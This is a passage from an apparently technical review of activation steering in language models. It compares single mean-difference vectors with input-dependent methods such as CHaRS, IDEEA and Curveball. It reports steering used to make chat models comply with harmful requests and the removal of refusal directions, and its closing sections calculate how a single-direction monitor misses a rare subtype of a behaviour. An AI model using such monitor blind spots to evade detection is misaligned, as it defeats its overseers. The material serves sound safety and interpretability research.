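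Robertson and colleagues also check whether different instruction pairs give different directions. They average the difference vectors for each of the five pairs and compute the cosines between the five averages. If some averages point in similar directions to each other but not to the rest, they keep the largest group of pairs whose cosines with one another all exceed 0.7.

This check can identify odd instruction pairs that disagree with the others, but not whether they are harmful. For hallucination in Gemma 2 2B, dropping two pairs raised the score by 3.2 points. In Gemma 3 27B, dropping the two odd pairs for the same concept lowered the score by 1.3 points in matched comparisons. Robertson and colleagues therefore run a pilot of ten comparisons at the same layers and strengths. They drop pairs only if the text stays at least as coherent on average and the advantage grows with steering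 strength. Six of 60 cases met these conditions. Apart from hallucination, the gains were between 0 and 1.6 points.

Removing the most inconsistent instruction pair did worse, lowering the score by an average of 0.7 points across eight concepts in Gemma 3 27B.

Scaling difference vectors to unit length before averaging was more useful in that model, where it improved results for 12 of 20 concepts and never lowered a result by more than a point. The largest gain, 6.5 points, was for a concept about the Golden Gate Bridge, where a few difference vectors were about ten times as long as the rest. The other two models had fewer such outliers, and the rule for when to apply scaling did not generalize to them.

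### Directions that change with the question

According to Robertson and colleagues, these repairs can't fix a direction that changes from question to question. They measure this with "granularity", the average cosine between difference vectors for the same question divided by the average over all vectors. Steering tended to work less well for concepts with higher granularity. Their tables imply rank correlations of −0.38, −0.45 and −0.51 for the three models.

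But the changes in direction look fairly small. The highest granularity in their tables is 1.30. If the instruction pairs scatter independently around each question's own direction, a granularity of 1.30 would mean that a typical question's direction is about 29 degrees from the overall average. The real angle may be larger, because a fifth of the comparisons between questions use the same instruction pair, which raises their cosine similarities.

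They also attribute 42 percent of the variation among difference vectors to the question. With 100 questions and only five instruction pairs, noise alone would give about 20 percent. Correcting for this lowers the share to roughly 30 percent.

One attempted remedy was to steer along the direction in which the questions' averages varied most, instead of along the mean, but the score fell by 18.8 points on average. A second large eigenvalue indicates a difference between subtypes, and steering along its eigenvector need not produce the behavior at all. A vector for one subtype would have to combine the mean with a step along that eigenvector.

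### What averaging over two clusters costs

Suppose that the difference vectors form two tight clusters, all with length 1. A share $w$ points along $\mu_1$, the rest along $\mu_2$, and the angle between them is $\theta$. The steering vector's components along the two directions are

$$s\cdot\mu_1 = w + (1-w)\cos\theta, \qquad s\cdot\mu_2 = (1-w) + w\cos\theta$$

A value of 1 would be the push that a cluster gets from its own vector.

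| Angle | Shares | $\bar R$ | Push for the larger cluster | Push for the smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 50 / 50 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 90° | 50 / 50 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90° | 90 / 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 120° | 80 / 20 | 0.72 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| 180° | 50 / 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average direction helps both clusters when they are equal in size and less than 180 degrees apart. When the clusters are unequal and at right angles, the average works well for the larger one and barely affects the smaller. With an 80/20 split, it pushes the smaller cluster the wrong way once the angle exceeds about 104 degrees. $\bar R$ doesn't reliably distinguish these outcomes, since it is 0.71 in a case where both clusters benefit and 0.72 in a case where a fifth of the inputs get worse.

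For equal clusters, lengthening the added vector can make up for the averaging. To push both clusters fully along their own directions, the vector must have length $1/\cos(\theta/2)$, which is 1.4 at 90 degrees, 2 at 120 degrees and 3.9 at 150 degrees. The extra length may make the text less coherent.

These figures are based on the assumption that only the component along a cluster's own direction matters. In the refusal cones described earlier, perpendicular directions sometimes work too, so the loss in practice may be smaller.

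The measured angles between clusters' directions can be large. *MAST* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) divided the examples for each of four visual tasks into five clusters in the vision-language model LLaVA-v1.5. The average cosine between the clusters' directions was 0.03 for judging distance, 0.06 for depth, 0.22 for spatial relations and 0.36 for counting. But each direction was the difference vector of a single representative example. In the earlier example with one true direction and a lot of noise, single difference vectors had an average cosine of 0.09, so cosines this low don't by themselves show that the clusters need different vectors.

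### CHaRS

Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, propose a method called CHaRS that gives each activation its own shift. In theory, it models the activations with and without a concept as two Gaussian mixtures, which are sums of bell-shaped clusters in ordinary space instead of on a sphere. In practice, it works as follows:

1. Use k-means to find cluster centers $g_i$ among the source activations, where steering starts, and $h_j$ among the target activations.
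2. Use optimal transport, which looks for the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another, to decide what share $P_{ij}$ of the data should go from source cluster $i$ to target cluster $j$. The cost is the squared distance between centers, plus a term that favors spreading the data over several targets.
3. Give each source cluster a shift $D_i$ from its center to the weighted average of its targets.
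4. At run time, add a mixture of these shifts, with more weight on nearby clusters:

$$a \;\to\; a + \lambda\sum_i w_i(a)\,D_i, \qquad w_i(a) \propto p_i\, e^{-\lVert a - g_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of source data in cluster $i$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. With one cluster on each side, the method adds the plain mean difference.

CHaRS clusters whole activations, not difference vectors. Activations from text about cooking and text about law might form separate clusters even if the behavior shifts both by the same vector, so finding clusters of activations is not a reason to abandon a single vector.

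Abdullaev and colleagues tested CHaRS mainly on making seven chat models comply with harmful requests. CHaRS succeeded on 80 to 98 percent of the 104 test requests, depending on the model. That was 1 to 7 percentage points, or one to seven requests, more than adding one mean-difference vector. For at least two models, the reported result matches the best result across all the cluster counts tried. If the researchers chose the cluster count using the same 104 requests, the reported gains are somewhat too high.

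The success rate varied erratically with the number of clusters and depended heavily on how the clusters were matched. With five clusters in Qwen2.5-7B, optimal transport succeeded 95 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for a single vector. A poor matching can do much worse than a single vector. Matching each cluster to its nearest neighbor gave 77 percent, and spreading every cluster evenly over all targets gave 42 percent.

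CHaRS also reduced toxic text and changed the style of generated images more effectively than Linear-AcT. Linear-AcT shifts and rescales each coordinate separately, so the comparison doesn't show that CHaRS works better than a single vector.

### How much of CHaRS is still the plain mean?

Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, made the missing comparison for toxicity. However the clusters are matched, their shifts average to the ordinary steering vector when weighted by cluster size:

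$$\sum_i p_i D_i = s$$

The transport plan uses all the data in every source and target cluster, so the weighted averages of the cluster centers are the two overall means. CHaRS can differ from a single vector only if the weights $w_i(a)$ differ from the cluster sizes.

They may hardly differ with typical settings. If $\sigma^2$ is the median squared distance to the centers, a cluster whose squared distance is 20 percent below the median gets only about 10 percent more weight than its size alone would give it.

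Makarov ran the original CHaRS code on Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B and compared it with adding the plain mean difference at every layer. In all eight tests planned beforehand, the toxicity of CHaRS's output was within 10 percent of the mean difference's, or its fluency was within 2 percent.

A variant that separated inputs more sharply did better. It used 32 clusters, fitted them to individual tokens, and sent each token mainly to the nearest ones. A single vector already removed 76 to 85 percent of the toxicity. At high strength, the variant left less toxicity than the single vector did, by 37 to 39 percent in Gemma and 51 to 61 percent in Granite. But another map from the same clusters, which added nearly the same vector to every token, also left 14 to 30 percent less than the single vector. Some of the improvement may therefore come from finding a better single vector.

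### IDEEA

*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses clusters differently, and works on attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer. For each selected head, it divides the positive and negative activations into the same number of clusters, between two and six, and matches each positive cluster with a different negative one. It chooses the matching whose difference vectors have the highest average cosine with one another, out of all possible matchings (720 for six clusters). At run time, one version uses the vector best aligned with the current activation, and another uses the nearest cluster's vector.

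Wang and colleagues tested six models on TruthfulQA and multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. For each model, the table compares the first version of IDEEA with the better of two single-vector methods, Contrastive Activation Addition and Inference-Time Intervention (which adds one mean difference per head). The last two columns give results for less restricted versions.

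| Model | Better single-vector method | IDEEA | Without matching | Without matching, automatic cluster counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.757 | 0.785 | 0.661 | 0.613 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.752 | 0.792 | 0.798 | 0.742 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.810 | 0.798 | 0.820 | 0.810 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.704 | 0.815 | 0.663 | 0.638 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.770 | 0.749 | 0.777 | 0.757 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.463 | 0.572 | 0.489 | 0.403 |

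IDEEA did much better on two models, slightly better on two and slightly worse on two. SEA, a method that edits activations with projections instead of adding a vector, had the highest score on Llama 2 and Qwen2.5.

The least restricted version, which chose the number of clusters separately for each head, did not beat the better single vector on any model. Wang and colleagues conclude that the matching acts as regularization, which keeps the method from fitting noise. It does so by favoring vectors that point in similar directions, so part of IDEEA's success may come from staying close to one direction.

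### Curveball steering

Clusters are a poor description of a smooth curve. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, use kernel principal component analysis, which looks for the main directions of variation after adding products of coordinates to the data. A straight line in that larger space can be a curve in the original one. The method has three steps:

1. Describe each training activation by 20 kernel components, based on products of up to two or three coordinates, and compute the difference between the class averages.
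2. For a new activation, compute its components and move them along that difference.
3. Convert the result back to an activation approximately, and add back whatever the 20 components failed to capture.

The step in the kernel space is the same for every input, but its direction and length in activation space depend on where the input starts.

Raval and colleagues compared Curveball with a mean-difference vector on eight behaviors in two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. Curveball did better in ten of the 16 comparisons, the mean-difference vector did better in five, and one was a tie. In Llama, Curveball raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for the mean-difference vector. But the mean-difference vector raised the rudeness score by 86 points out of 100, compared with 26 for Curveball.

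Some of Curveball's largest gains over the straight vector are hard to interpret. On each of the four multiple-choice behaviors in Phi, the straight vector raised the probability by less than 3 points, while Curveball raised it by 93 points for corrigibility. The straight vector could have done poorly because the activations are curved, or because the layer or range of strengths was poorly chosen. A search like that of Robertson and colleagues would help distinguish these explanations.

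### Does curvature rule out a single direction?

To measure curvature, Raval and colleagues trained autoencoders that compress activations to a few latent coordinates and expand them again. For random pairs of activations, they divided the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path the trained networks allow, by the straight-line distance. They treat a ratio near 1 as a sign of flat geometry, but found many ratios well above 1.

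The ratio mixes units because it divides a path length in activation units by a straight-line distance in latent units. If the expanding network multiplied every latent coordinate by 5, the ratio would be 5 even in a flat space. Dividing by the distance between the two expanded activations would avoid this.

Even a corrected ratio would test a stronger claim than steering needs, because it measures the shape of all the activations, while the single-direction claim is only about how the behavior changes them. Suppose the negative activations lie along a half-circle, and the positive ones lie along an identical half-circle directly above it. Every difference vector is the same, so $\bar R$ is 1 and one vector converts each negative activation into its positive partner. But the path along either half-circle is 1.57 times the straight-line distance between its ends. The ratio can also be 1 when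 one vector isn't enough, as with two subtypes at right angles in a flat plane, which need two vectors.

Raval and colleagues also measured the direction in which Curveball moved each activation. The cosines between these directions and the overall mean difference had several peaks, which they take as evidence that different regions need different directions. But the directions depend on Curveball's kernel and its approximate conversion back to activations, so the peaks may not reflect how the model represents the behavior. Their main example was corrigibility in Llama, the only multiple-choice behavior for which the straight vector worked better than Curveball in that model (21 points against 17).

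They found more direct evidence by dividing the negative activations into clusters and computing a steering vector for each. The vectors differed considerably. The vectors would differ somewhat even if the behavior were encoded as a single direction, because the negative activations in a cluster share some noise, and subtracting them puts that noise into the cluster's vector.

### The price of extra directions

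Estimating more directions takes more data. If 250 difference vectors shared one direction with $\rho = 0.3$, their mean would be about 11 degrees from that direction. If a researcher split them at random into ten groups, each group's mean would be about 32 degrees from it. With two real clusters of equal size and the same noise, a separate mean for each cluster would be more accurate than one overall mean only if the cluster centers were more than about 22 degrees apart, even if every input went to the right cluster.

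Assigning an input to the wrong cluster can also do more harm than using one averaged vector for every input. If two equal clusters are 120 degrees apart, the averaged vector gives every input a quarter of the ideal push. Separate vectors with a 10 percent assignment error rate give 90 percent of inputs the full push, but give the rest half the ideal push in the wrong direction. The average push is still much larger with separate vectors, but those failures may be unacceptable in a safety application.

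Chen and colleagues' basic method raised accuracy on the depth task from 73 to 99.6 percent. In an extension that used a classifier to recognize the task, accuracy fell to 90.4 percent because the classifier often mistook depth questions for distance questions. The extension still helped on average across the four tasks. The original gains may also depend on the answer format, since they disappeared when the researchers built the vectors from instructions without answers.

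Input-dependent methods also need more storage and computation. CHaRS with 15 clusters on each side would need 30 centers of 4,096 numbers each, instead of one vector. Curveball compares every new activation with its training activations (up to 2,000) at each generated token.

Auditing becomes harder for the same reason. An auditor can test a fixed vector at several strengths, knowing that every input gets the same push. With CHaRS, the push can differ at every token, so the auditor also has to look for inputs that fall between clusters or far from all of them. Comparing the results with randomly relabeled data would require refitting the clusters and the matching for every relabeling.

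### When one imperfect vector is enough

A behavior that fails the test of the one-cluster model can often still be steered well. In Gemma 3 27B, for 17 of the 20 concepts, Robertson and colleagues found a single vector that scored above 80 out of 100. These included the concept whose direction varied most between questions. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, the mean-difference vector beat at least 97.5 percent of random vectors of the same length at 72.5 percent of the settings tested. Neither result required the difference vectors to form one symmetric cluster.

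One vector is probably adequate if it moves every known subtype in the intended direction on new questions, at a strength that leaves the text coherent. The researcher should report results for each subtype, because a good average can hide a small group that steering makes worse. A more complex method should then have to beat this vector, with layers and strengths searched equally thoroughly for both.

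### Monitors that read along one direction

A monitor detects a behavior by computing the score $\hat s\cdot a$, where $\hat s$ is the steering vector scaled to unit length, and raising an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Robertson and colleagues note that the same directions can be used for both steering and detection. They did not test monitors, so we have to calculate how a failed test would affect one.

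Suppose a behavior has two subtypes, which make up 90 and 10 percent of the training examples. Each shifts activations by 4 units along its own direction, and the two directions are at right angles. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the threshold allows 1 percent false alarms. A single-direction monitor would catch about 95 percent of the common subtype but only 3 percent of the rare one, and its overall detection rate of 86 percent would hide this gap.

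Two monitors, one for each subtype, would catch about 92 percent of both at the same total rate of false alarms. If the researcher doesn't know the subtypes, clustering the difference vectors might reveal them, but it would miss any subtype that isn't in the data. The rare subtype may be the most important one to monitor, particularly if someone is trying to avoid detection.

A failed test doesn't prove that a monitor is bad, because the best direction for detecting a behavior can differ from the mean difference. The right check is to measure how well the monitor detects the behavior on new examples, separately for each kind of request.

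### Claims that a behavior has been removed

To remove a direction, researchers subtract each activation's component along it:

$$a' = a - (\hat s\cdot a)\,\hat s$$

In the 90/10 example, this would leave the rare subtype with 99 percent of its original shift. The behavior could still appear to be gone in an evaluation made up mostly of the common subtype.

Two equal subtypes at right angles are harder to notice. Removing the average direction leaves each with 71 percent of its shift, and the two remainders point in opposite directions. The average activation is then identical with and without the behavior, so comparing averages reveals no difference. But a detector that responds to large values of either sign along the remaining line would still catch about 60 percent of cases, with a 1 percent false alarm rate. The model's later layers could use the same information.

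Abdullaev and colleagues tested refusal in six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. After they removed a single refusal direction, the models still gave no harmful answer to 9 to 21 percent of harmful requests. Using a direction that depended on the input instead lowered that share by 1 to 5 percentage points. The extra directions that CHaRS finds therefore explain some of these remaining cases, but most must have another cause.

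Researchers who claim a removal should name the direction, the layer and the kinds of examples they tested. To support the broader claim that the behavior is gone, they would need to train new detectors, including nonlinear ones, on the altered activations and try to elicit each subtype of the behavior from the altered model.
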